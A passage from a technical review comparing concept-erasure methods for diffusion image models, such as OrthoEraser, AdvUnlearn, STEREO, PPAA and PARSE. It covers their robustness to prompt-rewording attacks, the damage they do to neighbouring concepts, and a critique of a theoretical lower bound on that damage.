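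4. It puts the decoder directions of the coupled features side by side in a matrix $W_C$ and computes an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the space they span. The edit is then
$$d=\sum_{i\in S}z_iw_i,\qquad d^*=(I-QQ^\top)\,d,\qquad \tilde h=h-\lambda d^*$$

The vector $d^*$ is the closest vector to $d$ that is at right angles to every coupled direction. Subtracting any multiple of $d^*$ from an activation therefore leaves the activation's component along each of those directions unchanged.

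Suppose that, of the three concepts above, $a$ is the target, $b$ is harmless, and the prompt contains both, so that the features are $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Deleting $0.5a$ leaves $(0,\ 0.87)$, and encoding this again gives $b$ an activation of 0.75. Because this activation has changed from 0.5, $b$ counts as coupled. The projection changes the edit from $(0.5,\ 0)$ to $(0.375,\ 0.22)$. Subtracting the new edit once keeps $b$ at exactly 0.5 but leaves 0.125 of $a$. Increasing the edit strength to $\lambda = 4/3$ reduces $a$ to zero.

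At $\lambda = 3$, $b$ is still at 0.5, but $c$ becomes active at 0.125, although it is not in the prompt. The projection protects only the directions it is given, and a strong edit can push the activation into others. Shi and colleagues chose $\lambda = 3$ for the real model because lower values left some nudity, and at higher values the sample pictures began to drift from their prompts. A real layer has far more than two neurons, so the drift need not start at the same $\lambda$, but it may well arise in the same way.

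The protection is also only approximate. It keeps the activation's components along the decoder directions unchanged, but a trained autoencoder computes its features with separate encoder weights, so even a coupled feature can change. Later layers are also nonlinear, so Shi and colleagues call the method a first-order approximation. They expect it to work poorly with hundreds of targets, because a large protected set removes most of the edit, just as a long retain list does with double projections.

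### Where the FID of 1.15 comes from

OrthoEraser's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 look far better than SNCE's. Shi and colleagues compare the full method with three other edits:

| Edit | NudeNet detections | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Suppress sensitive features | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Suppress coupled features only | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
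| Suppress along the coupled features | 12 | 26.31 | 23.95 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

The OrthoEraser paper attributes the fall in FID from 16.64 to 1.15 to the projection. However, all three numbers in its row for plain suppression match SNCE's published result for twenty features, so the row looks like a copy of that result rather than a run of OrthoEraser with the projection switched off. Such copying seems to be common in the field. In the SNCE paper, Safe Latent Diffusion produces 72 detections of female genitalia, more than three times as many as the unedited model. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) lists the same eight counts in the same order but under different headings, with 72 as the count for bellies. The OrthoEraser paper repeats the SNCE version.

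The two FIDs may not come from the same number of images. He and colleagues generated 3,000 images, while Shi and colleagues name COCO-30K but don't say how many of its 30,000 captions they used. If they used all of them, the larger sample alone would lower FID somewhat. Such gaps between papers can be large. UCE has an FID of 22.87 in the SNCE paper but 46.21 in *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 captions.

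Sample size is probably not the whole explanation. If the original and edited models get the same prompt and starting noise and the edit does nothing, they produce identical pictures, and identical sets have an FID of zero at any size. A score of 1.15 therefore suggests that most of OrthoEraser's COCO pictures hardly changed. A simple reason is that $d$ is computed from the activations of the user's own prompt. If the nudity features are inactive, as they should be for a bowl of fruit, the program subtracts nothing, whereas SNCE always subtracts its fixed vector. This difference, which is unrelated to projection, could alone account for much of the gap.

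The methods also differ in layer, strength and choice of features. Isolating the effect of the projection would require running OrthoEraser at layer 10 on the same images with $d$ in place of $d^*$, and Shi and colleagues report no such run. The CLIP scores are a little easier to compare, because an average doesn't rise or fall systematically with the number of images, but all the other differences affect them too.

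The choice of layer may also explain the better erasure. When Shi and colleagues applied OrthoEraser at layer 9, it left 17 detections, as many as SNCE, which uses the ninth block. The 12 detections that otherwise separate the two methods are all of male chests, bellies and armpits. Both leave three detections of female breasts and one of female genitalia.

The second edit in the table is better evidence for the idea behind the method. Suppressing only the coupled features barely reduces nudity but clearly harms ordinary pictures, so the model does seem to use these features for harmless content. Whether protecting them helps with concepts close to nudity is still untested. COCO captions rarely activate the nudity features, so results on them are weak evidence about swimwear, which may partly activate those features and so be affected by the edit.

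Shi and colleagues also tried the method on newer models. On FLUX it removed 213 nudity detections, and on all the additional models the CLIP score fell by no more than 0.03. They don't report FID for these models.

### Detecting a concept and removing it

Cassano and colleagues examined how such an edit affects the pictures it does act on. They tested four existing autoencoders inside the U-Net, three on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one on SDXL Turbo. The best known is SAeUron, which a later section compares with twelve other methods. These methods multiply a feature by a negative number instead of just switching it off, because weaker settings leave the object in the picture. For SAeUron, the multiplier can be as low as −30.

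The features were good detectors. By the end of denoising, maps of where they were active closely followed the object's outline. But the edits pushed activations outside the original model's range. At the median strength, 28 percent of the values lay outside that range after SAeUron's edit, and 84 percent did on SDXL Turbo. Later layers were not trained on such values. A model that answers questions about pictures detected artefacts, such as grey patches and ghostly outlines, in 57 percent of SAeUron's pictures and 2 percent of the original model's.

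Cassano and colleagues therefore still used the features to detect the object but changed the edit. Where a feature detects the object, their method overwrites that patch of the activation grid and the patches next to it with copies of random patches from elsewhere in the same picture, so every value comes from the model itself. Artefacts fell to 16 percent with SAeUron's features, and from 50 to 16 percent with those of SAEmnesia, which trains each feature to match a labelled concept. When erasing objects, the SAEmnesia version preserved artistic styles better than the SAeUron version (98 against 88 percent recognised) but removed slightly fewer of the objects (91 against 95 percent).

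The new method does even better when people judge the images. In a sample of 150 images, people saw artefacts in 91 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures and in 10 percent of those with replaced patches. In a separate comparison of pairs, people judged both pictures bad a fifth of the time. The new method also did not reduce artefacts in human figures, where SAeUron's rate stayed at 31 percent.

The usual scores can miss the damage an edit does to pictures because they use ordinary captions, which don't trigger the edit. When SAEmnesia erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one feature, its CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.98, practically the same as SNCE's 30.97. Yet 98 percent of the pictures from its nudity test had artefacts, and 40 percent still did with replaced patches.

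Cassano and colleagues didn't test SNCE or OrthoEraser, which edit the text encoder with much smaller multipliers. But OrthoEraser subtracts three times the projected direction, so it too may push activations beyond the usual range, and its preservation scores wouldn't show this either.

### Writing the edit into the weights

All the edits so far in this section happen while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can skip them. Three methods from 2026 instead use sparse features to make lasting changes to the model.

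*Concept Acupuncturist* uses the autoencoder to produce training data. The program finds the cross-attention block whose features respond most specifically to the target, multiplies those features by a negative number, and records the output the block would then give. It trains only that block, to give the altered output for prompts with the target and the original output for other prompts. Training takes about half as long because the program has stored the block's inputs and doesn't need to rerun the denoising.

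Xiahou and colleagues tested *Concept Acupuncturist* on four targets: nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 they took their features from SAeUron, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The target was missing from 95.4 percent of pictures on average with *Concept Acupuncturist* and from 97.4 percent with SAeUron, but the FID on unrelated prompts was 82 with *Concept Acupuncturist* and 267 with SAeUron. Both FIDs are high partly because the samples were small. Xiahou and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the training on unrelated prompts probably helps, since SAeUron has no such step.

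On SDXL-Turbo, the method sometimes removed the whole person along with the nudity. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to training that suppresses the features for nudity without specifying what to draw instead. The model still generated people normally for ordinary prompts.

PEAK, the method of Jiang and colleagues, trains the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a loss that it computes from the features themselves:

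$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\text{mean}_{f\in F}\big(z_f^2\big)}_{\text{erase}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\text{mean}_{f\notin F}\big((z_f-z_f^{orig})^2\big)}_{\text{preserve}}$$

Here $F$ is the set of seven features chosen for nudity, $z_f$ is the activation of feature $f$ in the edited model, and $z_f^{orig}$ is its activation in the original. The first term drives the chosen features to zero, and the second keeps all the others at their original values. Because the retain set consists of features, nobody has to list neighbour concepts. Jiang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$.

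| Preservation weight $\lambda$ | NudeNet detections | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 582 | 26.63 | – |
| 0 | 0 | 16.64 | 184.85 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 26.26 | 44.10 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 26.46 | 41.59 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 26.44 | 38.13 |

Training without the second term ruins the model, even though the loss then covers only seven features. Training can lower those seven in many ways, most of which evidently disturb everything else. Once the term is included, its exact weight matters little. At the chosen weight of 0.02, PEAK had the best CLIP score and FID of the ten methods compared.

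Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the features are separate by setting small groups of them to zero during generation. Zeroing the three features for breasts reduced detections of breasts from 283 to 7, but it also reduced detections of armpits from 115 to 38 and of bellies from 132 to 52. Either the features overlap, or a model that draws the chest covered usually covers the rest of the torso too.

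The third method, BLOCK, comes from *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* and works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Both have a small layer that passes the encoded prompt to the image network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the layer's output instead of its input. To erase a concept, the program takes every feature that is active for the concept's words and rewrites its decoder direction:

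$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{z^{\varnothing}_{\pi(i)}}{z^{t}_{i}}\;w_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $z^t$ and $z^\varnothing$ are the activations for the target and for an empty token, and $\pi$ pairs each target feature with an empty-token feature. When the target's features activate, they now sum to the output for an empty token. Unlike SNCE and PEAK, BLOCK does not exclude features that the target shares with harmless words, so it probably harms neighbour concepts.

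Its average results don't show much harm. On FLUX, it erased single objects in 93.2 percent of pictures and kept other objects recognisable in 96.6 percent, compared with 87.5 and 82.3 percent for UCE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it also preserved other objects better than UCE (93.0 against 82.2 percent) but erased fewer targets (68.0 against 84.5 percent). When erasing nudity on FLUX, it reduced detections from 605 to 153 and raised FID only from 21.3 to 22.8. UCE left 173 detections and had an FID of 30.7.

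Erasure scores for artistic styles have a high baseline because unedited FLUX draws a recognisable version of the requested style in only 31.8 percent of pictures. A method that did nothing would therefore appear to erase styles 68.2 percent of the time. UCE scored 67.4 percent, which means it had no visible effect, while BLOCK scored 88.6 percent.

A transcoder can also work poorly on concepts that weren't in its training data. The researchers trained one for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on five styles, then erased each of ten styles, including those five. Erasure was 71.2 percent for the five training styles and 52.6 percent for the rest. Other styles remained recognisable in 69.6 percent of pictures when the researchers erased a training style, and in 51.0 percent when they erased one that wasn't in the training data.

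The paper calls the change permanent because the transcoder replaces a layer that the model needs. This is true only if the original layer stays private. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are already public, so a user can put the old layer back.

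## Erasure trained to withstand reworded prompts

Most of the edits described so far start from a few words that name the target, and some rewordings of a request get past them. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then ran UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that rewords prompts. The attack brought nudity back for 73 percent of the test prompts. To prevent this, several groups train the model to withstand many inputs for the same concept, which usually damages harmless images more.

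### Training against a growing set of inputs

AdvUnlearn, the method of Zhang and colleagues, repeatedly searches for an input that still makes the partly edited model draw the target, then applies the ESD loss to that input. Each update changes which inputs still produce the target, so over a thousand rounds the erasure covers an increasingly wide region around the target's name.

The search strengthened erasure but made ordinary pictures much worse, so Zhang and colleagues added a retain term with 243 prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the name of an everyday object. The table shows how often the attack recovered nudity from each version.

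| Version | Part edited | Nudity recovered | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with search | U-Net | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| ESD with search and retain term | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn (search and retain term) | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

In the U-Net, the retain term undid about 80 percent of the rise in FID but also gave up about 70 percent of the added robustness. Editing the text encoder gave a much better compromise between robustness and image quality. For Van Gogh and churches, AdvUnlearn beat ESD on both measures. The attack recovered churches for 6 percent of prompts with AdvUnlearn, compared with 60 percent with ESD, and FID was 18.06 compared with 20.95.

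These FIDs probably understate the damage to harmless images, because the retain prompts for nudity name COCO objects and the test uses COCO captions. A language model also removed every retain prompt it classified as relevant to the target, to avoid teaching the target again. This filter can exclude the neighbouring concepts that most need protection, which may be one reason AdvUnlearn scored only 0.36 for "person" in the CARE test.

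Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, see an "inherent conflict" between defending against ever more inputs and keeping harmless pictures intact. Their method therefore separates the search from the final erasure. The first stage alternates between erasing and searching, but only to collect inputs that bring the target back. The second stage returns to the original model and erases the whole collection at once. Its training goal builds on a formula for combining prompts:

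$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)+\sum_j \eta_j\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(p_j)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)\big]$$

The weight $\eta_j$ is negative for the collected inputs and positive for a harmless replacement concept, which gives the model something to generate instead of the erased one. STEREO uses no separate retain set. It still produced the worst pictures of people in the CARE test. The next section compares how STEREO and other methods affect neighbouring concepts.

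### Why a wider erasure reaches neighbours

Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, studied how much of the text space an erasure has to cover. When they erased one text vector for a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, other vectors for the same concept, with cosine similarities of at least 0.6 to the erased one, stopped working too. The vectors that could still bring the concept back had similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4. A concept therefore seems to occupy a space with several dimensions. When they used STEREO's second stage to erase two such vectors, an attack still recovered the concept in 85 percent of cases. When they erased three, the attack succeeded in 3 percent.

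The same geometry means that erasing more vectors can also erase a harmless neighbour. Suppose the neighbour has a similarity of 0.4 to each erased vector, and the erased vectors are at right angles to one another. Its similarity to the space spanned by $k$ of them is $\sqrt{k\times 0.4^2}$, which is 0.40 for one vector, 0.57 for two and 0.69 for three. If the threshold of 0.6 also applies to neighbours, adding the third vector makes the erasure robust but also erases the neighbour. Real vectors overlap, so the similarity rises more slowly, but adding a vector never lowers it. The threshold is rough because Nguyen and colleagues derived it from only five concepts, using only vectors that produce the target.

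The damage also depends on where the edit moves the target. ESD and STEREO push it away from its old position. Nguyen and colleagues say this can disturb unrelated concepts because the push has no clear destination. Their own method, SuMa, maps the target's whole space onto a nearby one for a more general concept, so a garbage truck might become a semi-trailer truck. For the English springer, the replacement SuMa computed was closer to the target than one given in words (a distance of 0.72 against 0.96), so the weights need to change less.

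### Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, from October 2026, separates robust methods such as STEREO and SuMa into two parts, a search and an erasure objective, and attributes most of the damage to the objective. It argues that existing objectives either change the weights without limit or force the target onto a fixed point, and that both distort nearby concepts. Its method, PPAA, replaces only the objective.

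The evidence for this diagnosis is mixed. SuMa uses the same kind of search as STEREO and reports much better image quality, so the objective clearly matters. But when Zhang and colleagues kept the ESD objective and added a search, FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48, so the wider set of inputs also harms image quality. The paper says PPAA could work with STEREO's search but reports no test of the combination.

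A developer gives PPAA the target $p_e$, such as "Barack Obama", and a generic replacement $p_g$, such as "person". PPAA then trains the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ with four losses. Below, $W$ is either matrix and $W_0$ is its original version.

1. The push loss makes the target's output less similar to what it was:
$$L_{push}=\max\big(\cos(Wp_e,\,W_0p_e)-m_{push},\;0\big)$$
It falls to zero once the similarity reaches the limit $m_{push}$, and the pushing stops.
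2. The pull loss keeps the target's output from moving too far from the generic concept:
$$L_{pull}=\max\Big(m_{pull}-\frac{\cos(Wp_e,\,W_0p_g)}{\cos(W_0p_e,\,W_0p_g)},\;0\Big)$$
With $m_{pull}=0.4$, the target must keep at least 40 percent of its original similarity to "person".
3. A third loss keeps the output for "person" pointing in its original direction. It has a weight of 32, and the others have a weight of 1.
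4. The last loss keeps the noise prediction for an empty prompt unchanged at the noisiest step.

At the start, only the push loss is above zero. The pull loss takes effect if the push moves Obama too far from "person". This loss uses a ratio because starting similarities vary widely. Across 50 celebrities, they averaged 0.48 but ranged from 0.13 to 0.88, so some would start below a fixed minimum of 0.3. When the researchers replaced the ratio with a fixed minimum, the trade-off between erasure and preservation got worse.

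The main test measures damage to "peers", the paper's term for neighbouring concepts of the same kind as the target that the method doesn't use in training. In the paper's example, the target is Barack Obama and Will Smith is a peer. The researchers erased four celebrities and four artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and generated pictures of 50 other celebrities or in 50 other styles. They compared these with the original model's pictures using CMMD, a measure of distance between sets of images. Like FID, it is lower when the sets are more alike. The paper gives the peer results only as graphs, in which PPAA has the best trade-off of the eight methods for both celebrities and styles.

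However, few of the 50 are close peers. Will Smith isn't on the list and appears only in sample pictures. The paper warns that a careless erasure of Obama could also suppress "African American", but Neil deGrasse Tyson is the only Black man on the list. All 50 artists' names begin with A, which excludes Cézanne and Munch, who are much closer to Van Gogh than most of the artists listed. The comparison also gives methods that normally preserve a list of concepts, such as UCE, only the generic one. This fairly tests whether methods protect unseen peers, but it probably makes UCE look worse than it would in ordinary use.

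For nudity, the paper gives exact figures for robustness and general image quality. The CCE attack supplies a new text vector instead of ordinary words, and the DUO method trains the model to prefer safe pictures to unsafe ones.

| Method | Recovered by UnlearnDiffAtk | Recovered by CCE | CMMD on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| PPAA | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |
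| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |

PPAA changes ordinary pictures the least, but reworded prompts still bring nudity back 83 percent of the time. It might well damage ordinary pictures more if a search widened the set of inputs used in training.

The researchers also erased Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse from FLUX. A detector found the target in 1 percent of PPAA's pictures, 33 percent of UCE's and none of ESD's. The CMMD was 240 for PPAA, 268 for UCE and 1,512 for ESD. ESD visibly changed Donald Duck.

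PPAA normally pushes both the words that name the target and the end-of-text token. In a small experiment, the researchers pushed only the words, and the background and pose in sample pictures changed less. This suggests a further improvement and fits the earlier finding that the end-of-text tokens collect the meaning of the whole prompt.

### Preserving concepts without retained data

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (February 2026) attribute weak erasure to the choice of target word. After ESD erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model's response to "naked" changed a good deal, but its responses to "sexual" and "erotic" hardly changed. AEGIS therefore computes a text vector near the centre of this group of related words and trains the model away from it. Like AdvUnlearn, it also searches for inputs that bring the erased concept back.

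AEGIS has no retain set. It penalises the distance between the new weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$, and corrects each training step when erasing and preserving conflict. If $g_e$ is the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$ is that of the penalty, the corrected gradient is

$$\hat g = g_e-\omega\,\frac{g_e\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

At $\omega=1$, this removes the part of the step that moves the weights directly away from their original values, but still lets them move perpendicular to that direction. $\omega$ starts at zero, so that erasure comes first, and increases during training.

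| Version | Nudity recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 8.5% | 17.43 |
| Without the computed vector | 52.1% | 17.54 |
| COCO retain set instead of the weight penalty | 9.9% | 18.15 |
| Without the gradient correction | 26.2% | 19.84 |

The computed vector makes the erasure far stronger without worsening FID, so robustness doesn't always reduce average image quality. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack recovered nudity for 26.8 percent of prompts, and FID rose from 16.15 to 17.08.

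AEGIS's lead over AdvUnlearn is smaller than the paper's table shows. The table gives AdvUnlearn a recovery rate of 64.8 percent, which matches the U-Net version, but pairs it with the FID of the text-encoder version, whose recovery rate was 21.1 percent.

The main comparison measures preservation only by FID and CLIP score, so it doesn't show how erasure affects neighbouring concepts. A penalty on weight changes treats all concepts alike, and earlier experiments that switched off neurons showed that even a very small edit can do noticeable harm. The centre of a group that includes "sexual" and "erotic" may also be closer to swimwear than the word "nudity" is.

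### Expanding both lists, and a combined score

PARSE, a method from July 2026, widens what it erases and what it protects together. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, describe these steps:

1. For every word or word fragment in the text encoder's vocabulary, the program records how it steers the denoising.
2. It finds the entries that steer most like the target and keeps those whose pictures usually show it. For "apple", this drops "fruit". The remaining entries form the erase set, and the rest of the vocabulary becomes the retain set.
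3. It removes from the erase directions everything they share with the retain directions, then projects what is left out of the value vectors in cross-attention.
4. It searches for inputs that still produce the target. If enough of a new input's direction lies outside both sets, the program adds that part to the erase set. It repeats this up to five times.

The retain set averages about 40,000 entries, far more than the 768 that can span the whole text space. If applied exactly as written, the third step would leave nothing to erase, so the program presumably protects fewer directions than the formula implies.

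On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CCE attack recovered nudity in 3.4 percent of cases with PARSE and 5.4 percent with STEREO. PARSE's FID was 14.24, almost the same as the unedited model's 14.23, while STEREO's was 16.71. Without the protection in step 3, PARSE's FID rose to 15.20 and its recovery rate to 4.2 percent. PARSE also did well in a test on its retained concepts, but it explicitly protects those concepts. In a sample picture, it still drew a tow truck after erasing garbage trucks.

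Saha and colleagues combine robustness and preservation in one number, the Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS). With $A$ for the percentage of successful attacks, it is the harmonic mean of two parts:

$$a=1-\frac{A}{100},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+\ln(1+\text{FID})},\qquad \text{BEUS}=\frac{2af}{a+f}$$

Perfect erasure can largely make up for ruined pictures in this score, because the logarithm shrinks differences in FID so much. A harmonic mean would normally prevent this, since it is low if either part is low. The next table applies the formula to Komaei Koma and colleagues' results for nudity, with the share of nudity left on ordinary prompts as $A$. The last column shows how much worse each model became at drawing the rewritten, harmless versions of risky prompts.

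| Edit | Nudity left | FID | BEUS | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical flawless edit | 0% | 17.87 | 0.405 | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 18.48 | 0.402 | −64.5% |
| UCE | 6.5% | 18.24 | 0.398 | −1.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 73.11 | 0.317 | −92.7% |

AdvUnlearn scores higher on BEUS than UCE, and almost as high as a flawless edit, despite doing far worse on the rewritten prompts. EraseDiff can draw hardly any of those prompts but gets more than three quarters of the best possible score. An appendix describes a broader version of BEUS that adds CLIP score and two other image measures, but these are also averages over ordinary captions.

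### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure can work. In avoidance, the model can still draw the target, but the edit steers it away from the target when a user prompts for it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to draw the target whatever the input.

The researchers erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and tried several ways of bringing each one back. In one test, the original model did the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. A model that merely avoids the target should still be able to finish a picture of it. In the table, gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the target. The task vector method first trains the model to draw the target more often, then changes the weights in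 the opposite direction.

| Method | Recovered with a new text vector | Recovered from a half-started picture | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

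The methods that resist recovery best also do the most damage, but the amount of damage for a given level of resistance varies. In the first test, ESD-u has half the recovery rate of ESD-x and scores only about one point lower on harmless images. The task vector method resists recovery as well as STEREO and scores nearly eight points higher. The two categories also overlap, since STEREO appears to destroy the concept in the first test but still completes a fifth of the half-started pictures.

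Lu and colleagues conclude that destruction harms related concepts more than avoidance does. Their table covers only unrelated concepts, so this is partly an inference, though plausible. A model that can no longer draw a spaniel's coat can't draw any breed with that kind of coat, however the prompt is worded. With avoidance, the model can still draw the coat, and a related breed is harmed only if the edit also redirects that breed's name.

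Avoidance can still badly damage harmless images if it affects too wide a range of prompts. AdvUnlearn, which Lu and colleagues didn't test, changes only the text encoder, so the image network keeps its full ability to generate nudity and people. Yet the edited model often fails to draw a person when prompted for one.

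## Thirteen methods compared, and a lower bound on damage

In most of the comparisons so far, the methods that erased a target most thoroughly also did the most damage to neighbouring concepts. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that no method can avoid this trade-off. They compared thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and proved a lower bound on the damage, which grows with the overlap between the target's activations and those of other concepts. The comparison is useful, but the proof relies on assumptions that make the bound much weaker than it looks.

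### Measuring the overlap

The definitions refer to one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through denoising. For a prompt $p$, let $\Phi(p)$ be the layer's output averaged over all positions in the picture. The activation region $R_c$ of a concept $c$ is the set of $\Phi(p)$ for all prompts whose picture shows $c$. Single points have no volume, so the definition adds everything within a distance $\rho$ of them, which gives $R_c^{(\rho)}$. The overlap coefficient of a target $u$ is then

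$$\kappa=\frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

This is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1.

Volumes in a space with so many dimensions are impractical to compute, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from samples:

1. They run 50 prompts for the target, for each of ten candidate neighbours and for each of three unrelated concepts. The prompts differ only in the concept's name.
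2. They average each concept's activations and keep the candidates whose averages lie close to the target's.
3. They count how many of the target's 50 activations lie within $\rho$ of some neighbour's activation. For $\rho$ they use the median distance between the target's own activations.

| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Neighbours found |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |
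| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |

Mares cover 78 percent of the horse's activations, donkeys 41 percent and mules 22 percent. For the castle, each neighbour covers only 5 to 12 percent.

The estimates depend on the layer and step at which the program reads the activations. The castle's $\kappa$ is 0.77 at step 10 of 50 and 0.27 at step 25. Across six layers, it ranges from 0 to 0.39. The order of the five targets changes much less.

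### The bound and its proof

Three more quantities enter the bound. The erasure error $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. The preservation error $\gamma$ limits how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average. The smoothness constant $L$ links activations to pictures: if two activations are a distance $d$ apart, the probabilities of drawing a given concept differ by at most $Ld$. This has to hold within the original model, within the edited one, and between the two. The theorem is

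$$\gamma\;\ge\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

The proof goes like this.

1. Take a prompt for which the original model always draws the target. After the edit, the probability is at most $\varepsilon$, so it has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. By the definition of $L$, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
3. The same minimum applies throughout the target's region, so prompts for other concepts whose activations lie in the overlap must move at least as far.
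4. At least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts lie in the overlap. Their average movement is therefore at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure ($\varepsilon=0$) and perfect preservation ($\gamma=0$) are then incompatible.

### Does the proof hold?

Step 4 relies on an assumption in the appendix, "mass-volume regularity", that a random prompt about another concept lands in the overlap with probability at least $\kappa$. The definition of $\kappa$ doesn't guarantee this, because $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region, whereas $\gamma$ averages over prompts for all other concepts. According to the appendix, the assumption holds if activations are spread roughly evenly over each concept's region.

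An even spread isn't enough. Suppose the horse's region has a volume of 1, all other regions together have a volume of 100, and the overlap is 0.81. Then $\kappa$ is 0.81, but only 0.81 percent of evenly spread prompts about other concepts land in the overlap.

The study's list contains 64 concepts besides the horse. Seven of these are neighbours of the horse, and Wang and colleagues report negligible overlap with the rest. Even if every prompt for those seven landed in the overlap, they would make up 11 percent of all prompts rather than 81 percent, and the guaranteed damage would shrink to about a seventh of the stated value.

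The experiments average only over the neighbours, which makes the assumption more plausible. It can still fail, because the share of horse activations close to a mare's can differ from the share of mare activations close to a horse's.

Step 3 has a more basic problem. Steps 1 and 2 apply to prompts that produce the target. A donkey prompt produces no horse, so erasing horses doesn't require changing how the model handles it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless assume that every activation in the horse's region has to move, whatever the prompt. The edited model still receives the prompt, so it can treat two prompts differently even if their activations coincide at one layer.

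A program could run the original model, check every picture for horses, and replace each picture that contains one with a picture of an empty field. If the detector were perfect, $\varepsilon$ would be zero and the images for donkey prompts wouldn't change. NLCE already does something similar when it has several targets, since it leaves alone any prompt that isn't close to one of them.

The smoothness assumption does not rescue step 3. It applies to any two prompts, so if a horse prompt always gives a horse and a donkey prompt never does, their activations must be at least $1/L$ apart. That is as far as a perfect erasure has to move the horse prompt's activation. Close overlap with the horse prompt is therefore possible only for prompts whose pictures already show a horse at least some of the time, such as those for mares and stallions. Erasing horses has to change these pictures, but few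 people would call that collateral damage.

The theorem makes more sense as a claim about edits that affect similar activations alike. Many weight edits probably do this, at least in part. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's text vectors during generation, seems to be an exception for some targets. It removed castles from 98 percent of pictures and preserved 98.2 percent of their neighbours, and Wang and colleagues detected no shift in activations at the layer they measured. But a method that relies on the prompt has to detect every prompt that leads to the target, and SEOT did less well on horses, which came back in 38.5 percent of pictures when the prompt described their usual setting.

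### Putting numbers into the bound

For the horse, $\kappa$ is 0.81. With $L=0.0035$ and perfect erasure, the bound is $0.81/0.0035\approx231$. STEREO moved the activations for the horse's neighbours by 233.4 on average.

The match is much less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues calculated $L$ by dividing $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ by the measured displacement. Putting that $L$ back into the formula has to return roughly the same displacement.

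The paper has a better argument in its STEREO results, where the calculation gives nearly the same $L$ for all five targets, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, so displacement was almost proportional to $\kappa$. However, the theorem requires $\kappa$ and displacement to come from the same layer, and here $\kappa$ comes from the middle of the U-Net and displacement from a later layer. With the paper's $\kappa$ values for that later layer, $L$ ranges from 0.0015 for the cat to 0.0050 for the castle.

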